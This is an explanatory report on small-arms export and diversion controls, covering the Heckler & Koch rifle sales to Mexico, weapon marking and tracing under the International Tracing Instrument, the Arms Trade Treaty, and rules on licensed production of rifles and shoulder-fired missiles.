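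The convictions therefore rested on the trade law alone. The local news site NRWZ reported that the campaigner Jürgen Grässlin attributed the milder sentences to this. The reliance on trade law also explains the acquittals over the 370 rifles. BAFA had issued the licence for those rifles automatically, as a supplement to the ministry's, without looking at the certificate. Since the false certificate had not deceived BAFA, there was no fraud under the trade law.

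The human rights organisation ECCHR called the judgment a landmark, but the full title of its statement, *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021), also refers to "deadly gaps" in German export controls. The gap looks fairly simple to close, though, because Parliament could amend the War Weapons Control Act to match the trade law. The ministry might also be able to write the permitted states into the licence, but the court left open whether the law allows that.

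The financial penalty was harsher than the sentences. The Stuttgart court confiscated €3,730,044, the company's full revenue from twelve deliveries to excluded states, and the Federal Court refused to deduct the cost of making the weapons. Heckler & Koch objected to losing more than its profit when none of its directors had committed an offence. Grässlin saw the confiscation of more than the profit as a clear signal to the arms industry.

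It is hard to judge how strongly the confiscation deters other companies. Heckler & Koch took in about €10.85 million from small-arms deals with Mexico between 2006 and 2011 and lost roughly a third of it. The last part of the confiscation became final in March 2024, almost 15 years after the last of these deliveries. A company expecting a small chance of such a penalty, many years later, might still find the sale worthwhile. But the case brought a long public trial, and Heckler & Koch said it had changed its compliance system and now audited potential distribution partners.

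The end-user certificates gave prosecutors a written statement to compare with the actual deliveries, and without it they would have had no fraud to prove. But the certificates didn't keep the rifles out of Guerrero, and a German court had no power to bring them back.

### The same weakness in Argentina

The Argentine diversion of the 1990s, in which rifles certified for Panama and Venezuela reached Ecuador, was a cruder deception. The Mexican certificates gave the right country but the wrong states within it, which is harder to notice from abroad because the shipment arrives in the country named on the licence.

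The two cases also differ in who could check the exports. Germany itself licensed the sale to Mexico, so German officials handled the certificates and German courts could act on them. The Argentine rifles were a Belgian design, but Argentina made them under licence, so its government, rather than Belgium's, authorised their export.

The Mexican certificates were genuine documents from the proper authority. As in Argentina, the government that vouched for the sale was involved in it, so certificates that were harder to forge would not have helped much. Certificates offer little protection against theft or corruption after delivery. According to Small Arms Survey, Belgian-licensed FAL rifles have also reached organised criminals in Rio de Janeiro.

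### Mexico's own rifle

While Mexico was buying G36s, it was also developing a rifle that closely resembles the G36. Its army had about 146,000 G3s to replace. In May 2005 the defence ministry announced a six-year programme to make the G36 under licence, which would involve investing $45 million and buying German machinery for $27 million. The ministry then calculated that a Mexican design would cost $4.4 million to develop and produce, and chose that instead.

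The result was the FX-05 Xihuacóatl. It looks almost exactly like the G36, except that the cocking handle is on the left instead of on top, the carrying handle comes off and the stock has a different shape. The Mexican ministry and Heckler & Koch both say that it is not a licensed version of the G36. In January 2007 the company was investigating whether Mexico had copied parts of the firing mechanism, but it would not say whether it would act if Mexico had.

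The cost comparison is suspicious because $4.4 million for 146,000 rifles is only about $30 each. The figure probably covers development and a small first batch rather than the full replacement. It could still explain the decision, because a country that has made the G3 under licence already has a factory and trained workers, which lowers the extra cost of a new design.

The FX-05 outwardly resembles the G36, but whether it is an unlicensed copy or a Mexican design depends on its internal mechanism. Either way, the G36's end-user certificates did not prevent Mexico from making it, because they restricted where Mexico could send the rifles it bought and left its engineers free to learn from them.

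### Germany's rules on factories, old rifles and inspections

Germany's most far-reaching restriction applies to factories. By 2003 the government had what it called a "fundamental rule" against licensing exports of technology or equipment for new small-arms and ammunition production lines in third countries. Third countries are those outside the EU and NATO, except Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland, which Germany treats like NATO members.

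Such a rule would today cover the nine G3 licensees outside NATO but not the other six, which include Turkey, the exporter of G3s. Heckler & Koch has continued to share production with countries the rule permits. Under a 1998 agreement for 115,000 G36s, Spain was to make 100,000 itself. Greece wanted to build at least half of its 112,370. The rule also came decades too late to affect the plants that already existed.

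A second rule, the "new for old" principle, requires buyers to destroy the rifles they replace. Where possible, the contract also obliges them to destroy the new rifles when those go out of service. This reduces the supply of second-hand rifles, but it does not cover replaced production lines, such as the one Turkey kept for export.

Both rules are older than the Mexican deliveries, but checks after delivery came later. In 2015 Germany adopted a pilot scheme under which buyers outside the EU and NATO agree to inspections, and inspectors made the first visit, to India, in 2017. In 2019 the government decided that it would generally no longer approve small-arms exports to third countries. It would now normally refuse to approve a sale like the Mexican one, regardless of what the buyer promised in the end-user certificate.

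An inspection could probably have exposed the Mexican scheme. The certificates named particular police forces, so inspectors could have asked those forces to show the rifles and compared the serial numbers with the delivery records. An ordinary certificate names only a country, which would give inspectors much less to check. Inspectors also need the buyer's cooperation to gain access.

Evidence that inspections deter diversion is much harder to find. If inspectors find every rifle in place, the prospect of a visit may have deterred the buyer from passing the rifles on, or the buyer may never have intended to. Governments willing to accept inspections are also likely to be more reliable. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing these sales with similar ones that carried no right of inspection.

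### Would another supplier have stepped in?

Arms companies often reply to such restrictions that a refused buyer will go to another supplier, so the buyer still gets the weapons and the jobs go abroad. The Turkish contract of the 1990s partly supports this argument. Heckler & Koch won it against companies from Belgium, France, Israel, Singapore and the United States, and at least one of them would probably have taken the order if Germany had refused. The FX-05 suggests that some buyers can manage without a foreign supplier.

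Governments can weaken the argument by acting together. The EU's 1998 code of conduct on arms exports made it very difficult for one member state to license production in a country that another member had refused. The code would have constrained the Belgian and French bidders for a contract like Turkey's, though not the other three. The Arms Trade Treaty later extended some common duties on diversion well beyond Europe.

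Another weakness of the argument is that many of the alternative suppliers exist because of earlier licences. Sudan could turn to Iran for G3s in 1991 because a German company had set up the production line there. Each new licensee is a possible supplier for the next buyer that Germany refuses, so the argument becomes truer the more often governments accept it. It therefore works better for sales of finished rifles, which other companies could match within a year or two, than for licences to build a factory.

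Heckler & Koch has apparently decided it can do without some of these customers. In 2017 it vowed to stop selling to countries outside NATO and the EU, the first arms company to do so, according to DW. Nine years later it was making record profits, a decade after nearly going bankrupt, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Heckler & Koch macht so viel Gewinn wie noch nie* (2026). European rearmament probably explains much of that recovery, so the recovery is weak evidence of how a company would fare under the same restriction when demand at home is weak.

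## Marking and tracing: the International Tracing Instrument and how a found rifle is followed

Tracing starts with a rifle found with someone who should not have it and works back to the records, whereas the inspectors Germany sends to its customers start with a delivery record and look for the rifle.

Tracing a found rifle can work only if the factory marked it, somebody kept the records, and the governments holding those records will answer a foreign request. The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 sets standards for all three. It applies to every UN member, but no court can enforce it.

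### What the instrument asks of states

The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005) allows an alternative to the usual marks of maker, country and serial number. States that already used symbols with a code may keep them if other states can readily identify the country from the two together. Marking the year, model and calibre is optional.

The main mark belongs on a part the weapon can't work without, such as the receiver, which houses a rifle's moving parts. A mark on the barrel alone would be of little use because barrels can be replaced.

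The rule is weaker for weapons that armies already held in 2005. States promised only that these would be "duly marked", which need not mean that the mark shows the maker, country and serial number. Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots*, a chapter on the negotiations in its 2006 yearbook, points out that the promise covers only weapons that forces hold for their own use. It may therefore not cover stored surplus, even though leaks from government stocks are a key source of weapons for wars.

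The 20-year minimum for keeping export records has begun to run out. A state that recorded an export in December 2005, when the General Assembly adopted the instrument, could have thrown the record away in December 2025 without breaching the minimum. (The instrument also asks states to keep records indefinitely "to the extent possible".)

Only a state can make a tracing request, and only for a weapon found on its territory that it considers illicit. It has to explain why the weapon is illicit, give the weapon's marks, type and calibre as far as possible, and say how it will use the information. The state that receives the request can't dispute that the weapon is illicit. But it can refuse to answer if a reply would compromise a criminal investigation, break a confidentiality law or harm national security, or if the requesting state can't keep the information confidential. If it refuses, it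 has to give its reasons. Small Arms Survey thinks these exceptions give "broad cover" to a state that wants to avoid answering, but that the duty to explain makes bad faith easier to spot.

The definition of "illicit" also matters in the disputes over production licences. A weapon is illicit if its maker had no authorisation from the state where it was made. Permission from the design's owner is irrelevant. The Kalashnikovs that Bulgaria made after its Soviet-era licence expired were therefore not illicit on this ground, provided that Bulgaria had authorised them. Russia's 2006 proposal would have made such weapons illicit.

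### A political promise and a binding treaty

The instrument is politically binding, meaning governments have promised to follow it but have no legal duty to do so. The UN Firearms Protocol of 2001, a treaty attached to the UN convention against organised crime, covers some of the same topics and is legally binding on the states that have joined it.

| | International Tracing Instrument | Firearms Protocol |
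|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Political commitment | Binding treaty |
| States covered | All UN members | Those that have joined |
| Weapons covered | Small arms and most light weapons | Barrelled firearms that one person can carry |
| Sales between governments | Included | Many excluded |
| Mark at import | "To the extent possible" | Mandatory |
| Minimum period for records | 30 years for manufacture, 20 for the rest | 10 years |

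The treaty is often less useful than the International Tracing Instrument for tracing a military rifle. It may not cover a rifle that one government sells to another, and its ten-year record-keeping period is short for a weapon that can work for half a century.

Most of the states that spoke in the negotiations wanted the International Tracing Instrument to be a treaty. They included the European Union's members and the countries of Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The United States opposed a treaty throughout, and Egypt, Israel and Japan tended to oppose it too. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, a few states could block a treaty. The states that wanted one dropped that demand on the evening of 17 June 2005, a few hours before the group's mandate expired.

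Opponents of a treaty argued that it would take years to enter into force, bind only the states that ratified it and contain more cautious commitments. Supporters replied that governments would not change their own laws without a legal duty. The final text partly supports the opponents, because the non-binding instrument sets much longer record-keeping periods than the binding protocol. But the negotiators would not accept the protocol's rule on import marks even as a political promise, so dropping the legal duty didn't always produce a stronger commitment.

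Small Arms Survey calls the failure to make import marks mandatory a key weakness. Many countries were worried about the cost. Without an import mark, investigators have to start with the factory, which may have sold the rifle decades ago, and the rifle may have had several owners since. An import mark lets them start with a later owner, and they may not need the factory's records.

The negotiators also left out ammunition, which the European Union wanted to include and the United States did not, and they removed every reference to UN peacekeeping missions. A mission that captures weapons may ask a government about them, but the instrument doesn't commit the government to reply.

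### Following one rifle

Suppose soldiers in a country at war capture a Kalashnikov-pattern rifle from a rebel group. The tracing steps that follow are the ones the instrument provides for.

1. An investigator photographs the rifle and works out who made it. Factories in many countries have made versions of the Soviet design, so the design alone does not reveal the maker. Details such as the stock and the lettering beside the fire selector narrow the choice, and Interpol keeps a reference table of firearms for comparison.
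2. The investigator reads the marks. The receiver has a serial number and the number 10 inside two circles, which is the mark of a Bulgarian factory. On the other side is a small import mark with the name of a neighbouring country and the year 1999.
3. The government sends a tracing request to Bulgaria's national contact point. It explains that the rebels held the rifle illegally, and it encloses the photographs and the serial number.
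4. Bulgarian officials look up the number. They find that the rifle left in a consignment for the neighbouring country's defence ministry, which had signed an end-user certificate.
5. The government then asks the neighbouring country, whose army register lists the rifle at a depot until 2012. There is no later entry, so the trace stops there, with the depot as the last recorded holder.

Because of the import mark, the investigators could have skipped Bulgaria and asked the neighbouring country first. Without the mark, a refusal from Bulgaria or a gap in its files would have ended the trace at the fourth step.

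The trace still doesn't show how the rifle left the depot. A soldier may have sold it, rebels may have raided the depot, or the government may have armed the rebels on purpose. Finding out which happened takes ordinary detective work, such as interviewing the depot's staff or checking whether other rifles from the same consignment have turned up. An earlier expert group had said that a trace would normally end by identifying the last person or group to possess the weapon. The negotiators dropped that idea because they expected such identifications to be the exception.

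If the government armed the rebels, the same government has to answer the tracing request, and it can refuse on national security grounds. Better marking would do little to prevent such a refusal.

### Where the chain breaks

Tracing a licensed copy can go wrong at the first step, when investigators mistake the owner of the design for the maker. If an Iranian factory made a G3 rifle found in Sudan, Germany has no record of its serial number, even though the rifle may look German. Heckler & Koch might know how many rifles a licensee produced, but not who received them.

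Weapons are misidentified often enough that experts consulted for *The International Tracing Instrument* (2018), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, called it a critical challenge. They thought officials needed to make more use of the reference tools they already had. UN reporting doesn't help much, because states give no information on licensed production under the UN's reporting instruments (Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues, *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, 2026).

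How well an unlicensed copy can be traced depends largely on its marks. A state factory whose foreign licence has lapsed may keep stamping and registering its rifles as before, and these can be traced as well as licensed ones. A copy with another company's marks is harder to trace, because the marks lead investigators to a factory that never made it.

Conflict Armament Research sends investigators to war zones to record captured weapons. The organisation's *A Case For Tracing* describes how it showed the Turkish manufacturer GİRSAN two pistols with GİRSAN markings. The company confirmed that it had made one and that the other was an unlicensed copy. This ended the search in GİRSAN's records but did not identify who had made the copy. Around 2 per cent of the weapons the organisation traces are such counterfeits, but the share is much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan.

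If a rifle's serial number has been erased, investigators may be able to identify the factory that made it but not the consignment it belonged to. *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country* (Henwood, 2023) examines the damage on 126 firearms, mostly Kalashnikov-pattern, that Conflict Armament Research recorded over ten years in one unnamed country. People there had removed serial numbers and factory marks, and Henwood studied the traces of removal to identify the type of tool used. The study covers only weapons with erased marks, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

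Forensic laboratories can sometimes recover an erased number, depending partly on how the factory applied it. According to IANSA's *Emerging Technologies Affecting Small Arms and Light Weapons Controls* (2026), laser marking works on very small parts, but the marks are easier to erase and harder to restore. Polishing the surface and examining it under a microscope works in some cases.

Finally, a trace can fail because the records are missing. In 30 per cent of the traces that Conflict Armament Research attempted, the records were unavailable. Their holders had destroyed or discarded them or reported that they had "expired", or the state or company that held them no longer existed. Under the instrument, states are to collect the records of companies that close, but there is no equivalent rule for states that break up, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did.

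Age makes this worse. Conflict Armament Research could date 2,578 of the weapons it had recovered, and 64 per cent of these (about 1,650) were more than 30 years old. Their manufacturers could have discarded the records and still met the 30-year minimum. The organisation also says 71 per cent had passed the 20-year minimum for export records, but that figure is probably too high because it is based on the date of manufacture. A rifle made 25 years ago but exported ten years ago should still have an export record.

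A serial number is arbitrary, so it identifies nothing without the register that explains it. (A model's fingerprint can be different in this respect, since an investigator may be able to compare two models directly.)

### How often a trace succeeds

Nobody can calculate a reliable success rate for the instrument. States are supposed to report on their tracing every two years, but Giezendanner and colleagues found no single global data set even on seizures of illicit weapons, which would be the natural denominator for that rate.

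The UN's development goals include an indicator that, according to IANSA's *Marking and Tracing* (2021), covers weapons whose illicit "origin or context has been traced or established" by a competent authority. Even complete figures would therefore combine successful traces with cases where police learned a gun's origin in some other way.

From 2015 to 2019, Conflict Armament Research sent governments, manufacturers and other companies 3,087 requests to trace weapons found in wars. It received 1,238 formal replies, or 40 per cent. Seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the time, so many other recipients must have answered far less often than the average.

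A reply doesn't always lead to a successful trace. Some of the 1,238 replies gave the organisation everything it had asked for or more, while others contained nothing it could use. Most fell in between and gave a basis for further investigation. About a quarter of these led to a new request to somebody further along the supply chain.

The 40 per cent is also a poor estimate of how governments respond to one another's trace requests. Conflict Armament Research isn't a state, so the instrument gives it no right to an answer, and governments may well be more willing to reply to an official request. But a government that has armed rebels might be less willing to reply to the country they are fighting. The organisation's work also concentrates on wars, where weapons are old and supply lines are long.

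Tracing seems to succeed much more often in the United States. The US firearms bureau, ATF, received roughly 1.9 million trace requests for guns recovered from 2017 to 2021 and identified a buyer in about three-quarters of cases. To trace a gun, ATF contacts the manufacturer, then any wholesaler, then the shop to learn who bought it. Federal law requires licensed dealers to keep sales records and to answer trace requests within 24 hours.

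The two rates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't fairly reflect competence. An ATF trace usually stays within one legal system and succeeds when it finds the first retail buyer. That buyer may have sold the gun privately years before the crime, often without leaving a record. Still, the comparison suggests that tracing works well when record-holders have a legal duty to answer, a duty the instrument's negotiators decided against imposing.

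### Guns without serial numbers

Even the American system fails when a gun never had a serial number. People can make these "ghost guns" at home from kits or unfinished parts, and US federal law generally doesn't require them to add a serial number if the gun is for personal use. Police sent about 1,600 ghost guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures the US Supreme Court cited in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Some of that increase may come from police getting better at recognising and reporting them.

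The case concerned a 2022 ATF rule. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires commercial gun sellers to hold a licence, keep records, run background checks and sell only guns with serial numbers. Companies selling gun kits had argued that these requirements didn't apply to them because a box of parts was not yet a firearm. ATF's rule extended the act to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, and to some partly finished frames and receivers.

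In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. The act covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, and the Court found that at least some kits clearly met that description. One kit came with all the necessary parts, and someone who had never seen it before assembled it into a working pistol in 21 minutes.

The decision was fairly narrow. Because the challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, the Court only had to find that some products fell within the act. It left open whether the rule could apply to less complete kits or parts. The ruling did nothing about unmarked guns that people already owned, and little about guns made without a commercial kit, including printed ones.

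Unmarked weapons are common well beyond the United States. Gunsmiths in many countries build weapons by hand, and in some places these account for most of the firearms used in crime, according to the *Small Arms Survey report*, in which the consultancy Armament Research Services (ARES) summarizes research on craft-made weapons. The vast majority are hard to trace. Under the International Tracing Instrument, an unmarked weapon counts as illicit, and a state that seizes one must either mark and record it or destroy it. This keeps the weapon from going missing again but does not show where it came from.

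### What a trace produces

A successful trace produces information that other people have to act on. If several rifles from one consignment turn up in a war, the exporting government has a reason to refuse that buyer's next application. Prosecutors may be able to use the documents against a broker, and sanctions officials can identify the companies that supplied an armed group, but none of these actions recovers the other rifles.

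A reply to a trace request can cover much more than the weapon being traced. In answering the 3,087 requests, governments and companies gave Conflict Armament Research documents on the transfer of another 162 million items, most of them presumably ammunition.

The European Union pays for much of this work. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision in support of a global reporting mechanism* (2026), a project document, says that the organisation's database holds more than a million weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items. It credits the project with documenting thousands of diversion cases and supporting prosecutions and sanctions. However, the document was meant to justify three more years of funding, and it doesn't say how many prosecutions there were or how many export decisions changed. In some cases, it says, investigators discovered an unauthorised transfer within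 two months of the weapons leaving the factory, which could be early enough to stop the next delivery.

Fieldwork also gives a more representative picture of which weapons are reaching a war. A witness told the UK Parliament that investigators who examine weapons in person see "the 100 boring Kalashnikovs" that never appear in a rebel group's videos. They can also check for altered marks and establish where a weapon was on a particular date, sometimes well enough to satisfy a court.

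Conflict Armament Research gives governments 28 days to object before it publishes a case, and it may repeat parts of the investigation if they do. According to the EU document, governments answer the organisation's requests entirely at their own discretion. If a state doesn't reply, the organisation says it can't judge whether the transfer was legal. This is fair to the state, but it also means that a state loses fairly little by not replying.

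### The 2024 review and the 2026 meeting

UN members discuss the instrument at the same meetings as the 2001 Programme of Action, and the discussions have been repetitive. UNIDIR compared five meetings held between 2008 and 2016 and found that members had called for help with marking and record-keeping at all five. At four, they had asked states to set up or use national contact points, the offices that are supposed to send and receive tracing requests.

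The fourth review conference, in June 2024, recommended measures against diversion, many of which had been in circulation for more than 25 years, according to Giezendanner and colleagues. The conference's main new step was to create a technical expert group. UNIDIR lists the group's subjects as plastic frames and receivers, modular weapons, printed guns, and technology that might prevent diversion.

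Modular weapons complicate marking because their owners can swap major parts to change the calibre. One rifle may then have several serial numbers, and an investigator could trace the wrong one. At its first meeting, in New York on 4 and 5 June 2026, the expert group discussed having manufacturers designate one main part and entering only that part's number in national databases. To address erased numbers, the experts discussed stamping or mechanically engraving the serial number and using lasers only for the other marks. They didn't settle how deep a mark must be for a laboratory to recover it. These ideas come from the chair's summary, which states had not adopted as an agreed position.

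The wider meeting, held from 1 to 5 June, ended with states arguing over its final document. They adopted it by 128 votes to one, with one abstention, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the closing session. Iran had asked for the vote after failing to get the text to stress that the measures were voluntary. A late change made the measures "subject to" each state's constitutional and legal system.

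The United States dissociated itself from several paragraphs, including ones on technology transfer and long-term help for other states, and said that states should take more responsibility for meeting their own commitments. That is reasonable to ask of governments that can afford marking machines and digital registers, but without help, poorer countries are less likely to mark imported weapons. Cost was one reason states did not make import marking mandatory in 2005.

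The expert group meets again in 2028. It has until the 2030 review conference to agree on recommendations, which requires consensus.

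## The Arms Trade Treaty and the stricter rules on shoulder-fired missiles

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) applies when a government decides whether to allow an export, whereas tracing begins after a weapon has gone astray. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in April 2013, and it came into force in December 2014. Unlike the International Tracing Instrument, it is legally binding, but only on states that have joined.

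The Arms Trade Treaty covers weapons, ammunition and some parts, but not the know-how for making them. Several older agreements do cover know-how, and the strictest of these deal with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which far fewer countries have learned to make than rifles.

### When an exporter must refuse

The *Arms Trade Treaty* (official British edition, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2015) lists small arms and light weapons last of its eight categories, after tanks, warships and other heavy equipment. The treaty applies to exports, imports, transit and brokering. It doesn't apply when a state moves its own weapons for its own use, for example to troops abroad.

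Article 6 prohibits a state outright from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or another international agreement it has joined. The same ban applies if the state knows at the time that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If it only suspects such use, this ban does not apply and it moves on to Article 7.

Under Article 7, the exporting state must assess whether the weapons would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or assist serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It then considers whether anything could reduce the danger, such as a joint programme with the importing state. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export.

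Negotiators left "overriding" undefined. On one reading, a government may approve a risky export if it expects the benefits to peace and security to outweigh the risk. On joining, Switzerland declared that it would refuse an export whenever harm was more likely than not, and New Zealand declared that it would refuse whenever the risk was substantial. The European Union has its own "clear risk" test, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), which summarises talks held before the treaty's twelfth annual conference. Two governments could therefore reach opposite decisions on the same facts and both comply with the treaty.

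The treaty encourages exporting governments to reassess a licence they have already approved when new information emerges. At the talks in March 2026, the campaign group Control Arms used the war in Sudan to argue that governments should treat reassessment as a duty and that open-ended licences are inconsistent with that duty, but no delegation responded.

The treaty has a separate article on diversion. The exporting state must assess the risk of diversion and may respond by asking for more documents, checking the companies involved or refusing the sale. A state that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", such as warning other states that may be affected. Much of the article is optional, and it doesn't explicitly cover the diversion of ammunition.

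States must keep export records for at least ten years, half the minimum in the International Tracing Instrument. They must also report their arms exports and imports every year, though they may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Each state is responsible for enforcement under its own laws.

This last point would have mattered in the Argentine case of the 1990s. Yugoslavia, where some of those weapons surfaced, had been under a UN embargo since September 1991, and Article 6 would now forbid a transfer to a country under such an embargo. The treaty would have given other states firmer legal grounds for complaint, and it might have made some officials more cautious. But the government that had signed the export decrees would still have assessed the risk and made the decision.

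### Kits, drawings and machines

The treaty comes closest to regulating production in Article 4, which covers parts exported "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a weapon. A complete rifle kit fits that description. If Russia were a party, it would have to assess each shipment of kits to a foreign assembly plant as it would a shipment of finished rifles.

Article 4 no longer applies once a plant makes every part itself, as India's AK-203 factory can. The treaty's list does not include the drawings, training and machine tools that the factory needed to reach that point. The treaty mentions technology only in its preamble, in a line about not hampering legitimate trade for peaceful purposes, and does not mention licensed production.

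A UN group of government experts had discussed both technology transfer and production under foreign licence in 2008 as activities that a treaty might cover, so the omission wasn't an oversight. By then, governments had backed the idea of a treaty for several years, notably those of Costa Rica and the United Kingdom, whose foreign secretary endorsed it in September 2004, according to Small Arms Survey (2014). States eventually settled for a narrower text.

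When rifles made under licence are exported, the treaty treats them as ordinary exports by the country where they were made. Argentina, which is now a party, would have to assess an export of FN-designed rifles as it would any other. Belgium, FN's home country, would have no role, because the treaty doesn't require the exporting country to consult the design owner or its government.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers exports of ammunition but not of the machines that make it. Small Arms Survey reports that in the 2000s independent observers criticised Belgium for neglecting to consider whether licensees would comply before it approved ammunition projects, and that a planned Belgian-supplied factory in Tanzania became a prominent controversy. Major ammunition makers are also willing to sell the machines without any production licence, so a rule about licence agreements could miss those sales.

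Many states go further than the treaty requires. The treaty encourages states to apply its rules to the broadest range of weapons and requires each to keep a national list of the items it controls. Many base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list or the EU's military list, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP11* (2025). Both lists include production technology. A Belgian company therefore needs a licence to send rifle drawings abroad, but the requirement comes from rules other than the treaty.

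Many other parties still have no comprehensive control list. El Salvador, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo told the 2026 talks that they were drawing one up. None of the three is a significant source of weapons know-how, so the missing lists probably matter more for weapons that pass through these countries or are resold than for the spread of know-how.

The Arms Trade Treaty leaves out licensed production. Updating it would be slow because it has no clause for reviewing its scope, so a change requires a formal amendment. The UN's voluntary guidance doesn't fill the gap either. UN CASA's *National controls over the manufacture of small arms and light weapons* (2014) excludes licensed production abroad, treating it as a matter for transfer controls, and refers users to a companion standard on international transfers.

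### Who has joined, and what they report

By August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on that month's conference. The United States is one of the 25 and gave notice in 2019 that it does not intend to join. Turkey, which has exported G3 rifles made under licence, has also signed but not ratified. China is a party, and Russia has never signed.

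Membership is lowest in Asia, where only 23 per cent of states are parties, according to the ATT Working Group on Treaty Universalization's *Co-Chairs' Report to CSP12* (2026). A regional body for small-arms control in eastern Africa said that only two of its 15 members had joined the treaty.

Russia or the United States owned the design in 95 of the 212 cases of foreign production that Small Arms Survey counted in 2007 (about 45 per cent). Even if the parties amended the treaty to cover production technology, it would miss the original transfer in nearly half of such cases unless one or both countries joined.

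The parties' reporting record is mixed. Ten months after the deadline, 68 per cent had submitted their annual report for 2024, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). The comparable rate a year earlier was 63 per cent, and late reports usually raise the rate. New members account for part of the shortfall, since the rate was 83 per cent among the 61 states whose first reports were due for 2015.

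However, 31 per cent of the submitted reports were open only to other parties to the treaty. If that share applies to the 2024 reports, the public could read about 47 per cent of those due (68 per cent were submitted, and 69 per cent of those would be public). Governments can also exchange information on a restricted platform on the treaty's website, but none has ever done so.

The August conference in Geneva drew 110 states, including 91 of the treaty's parties. It asked a working group to keep discussing scope and control lists and to consider the "potential utility" of an informal group on them. It called on parties to regulate arms brokers and approved further guidance on assessing the risk of gender-based violence. It asked the next president to prepare a five-year strategy for adoption in 2027. The conference warned that unpaid contributions were putting the treaty's work, including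 future meetings, at risk.

It is difficult to establish whether the treaty has changed who gets weapons. EU members already had similar rules before they joined, so a refusal by Germany or Sweden to export weapons today is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. The states that joined may also have been becoming more cautious anyway. A convincing test would compare the change in a state's exports to risky destinations after it joined with the change over the same period in similar states that stayed out. Public reports are a poor basis for such a test because many are missing or restricted, and governments may report either the exports they authorised or those that took place.

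The evidence of changes in national law is better. The Gambia joined the treaty and is now rewriting its legislation to comply, and a trust fund has paid for 119 projects to help governments apply the treaty. These steps are useful, but they are mainly in countries that export few weapons.

### Rules that do cover licensed production

The 2007 Small Arms Survey chapter found only one international agreement that explicitly dealt with both the transfer of know-how for licensed production and the later export of the weapons produced. This was the Document on Small Arms and Light Weapons, which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted in 2000. The OSCE includes Russia and the United States as well as the countries of Europe.

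Under the document, a government should judge exports of production technology by the same criteria as exports of finished weapons. It should also "make every effort" to include in the production licence, where appropriate, a clause applying those criteria to the licensee's exports. Like the old Soviet export condition, such a clause is weak because it relies on the licensee to honour it. The commitment is political rather than legal, and it concerns new agreements, so it did not affect the licences that Bulgaria and other former Soviet allies already held.

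The EU's main rules on arms exports are in a legally binding Common Position, which member states adopted in 2008 to replace their 1998 code of conduct and revised in 2025. Each state still decides applications itself, using eight shared criteria. The 2008 text expressly covers exports for licensed production in other countries, including technology sent electronically. Article 5 requires officials to consider how the producing country might use the finished weapons and whether it might export them to an undesirable user.

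That lets officials refuse to approve the drawings because of the weapons that could later be made from them. It gives the EU no power over the factory after approval, even if circumstances change. For example, a French company licensed a pistol to the Serbian manufacturer Zastava in 1991, as Yugoslavia was sliding into civil war. Officials applying Article 5 to that request today would have to consider where the pistols might end up. If the request had come five years earlier, they might reasonably have approved it.

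The Wassenaar Arrangement has different members, including Russia, the United States and India but not China. Its 2002 guidelines on small arms contain the statement against unlicensed manufacture that Russia found useful. Its 2003 rules on shoulder-fired missiles are stricter than those guidelines.

| Agreement | Know-how | Weapons later made with it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Not covered, apart from kits of parts | Covered as exports by the factory's own state, if it has joined | Binding on parties |
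| OSCE Document, 2000 | Covered | Covered by a clause in the production licence, where appropriate | Political |
| EU Common Position, 2008 | Covered | Considered before approval of the know-how | Binding on EU members |
| Wassenaar small-arms guidelines, 2002 | Controlled through the munitions list | No specific rule on the licensee's exports | Political |
| Wassenaar missile rules, 2003 | Covered, because licensed production counts as an export | Re-export needs the supplier government's consent | Political |

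How much these commitments achieve depends on national law. In the United States, the State Department has to approve production licences, but in 2007 Congress had to be told in advance only about those worth more than $50 million. Most small-arms deals are smaller than that. An American deal the size of Heckler & Koch's $18 million agreement with Turkey would have fallen well below the threshold. Britain required a licence for technology "necessary" to develop, produce or use military equipment. Read narrowly, this could exclude machines that a rifle factory needs but other factories also use.

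### Why fewer countries learned to make missiles

A shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile is light enough for one person to carry and can bring down an aircraft several kilometres away. Most types home in on the heat of the aircraft's engines. Small Arms Survey examined production of these missiles up to August 2006 and found sharp differences between Soviet designs and all others.

Outside Russia, four countries owned missile designs that others were making: China, France, Sweden and the United States. They had passed the know-how to only six countries. Four of the six, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey, were NATO allies that made the American Stinger missile as a group, so the know-how was shared less often than the total suggests. The other two were Pakistan and South Korea. The survey found no confirmed unlicensed production of these designs, though it could not establish whether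 Pakistan had a licence for a Swedish one.

The Soviet Union had licensed its shoulder-fired missiles to nine countries. Bulgaria, China, Egypt, North Korea, Poland and Romania were still making them after their licences had expired, while the Czech Republic, Pakistan and Vietnam had stopped. China had probably licensed its version of the Soviet Strela missile to Pakistan, much as it licensed its version of the Kalashnikov to Bangladesh.

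These numbers are small, come from published sources, and may be incomplete. For instance, Iran's Misagh-1 is usually described as a version of a Chinese missile, yet Iran isn't among the six recipients. Still, a few missed cases wouldn't remove the large contrast with rifles.

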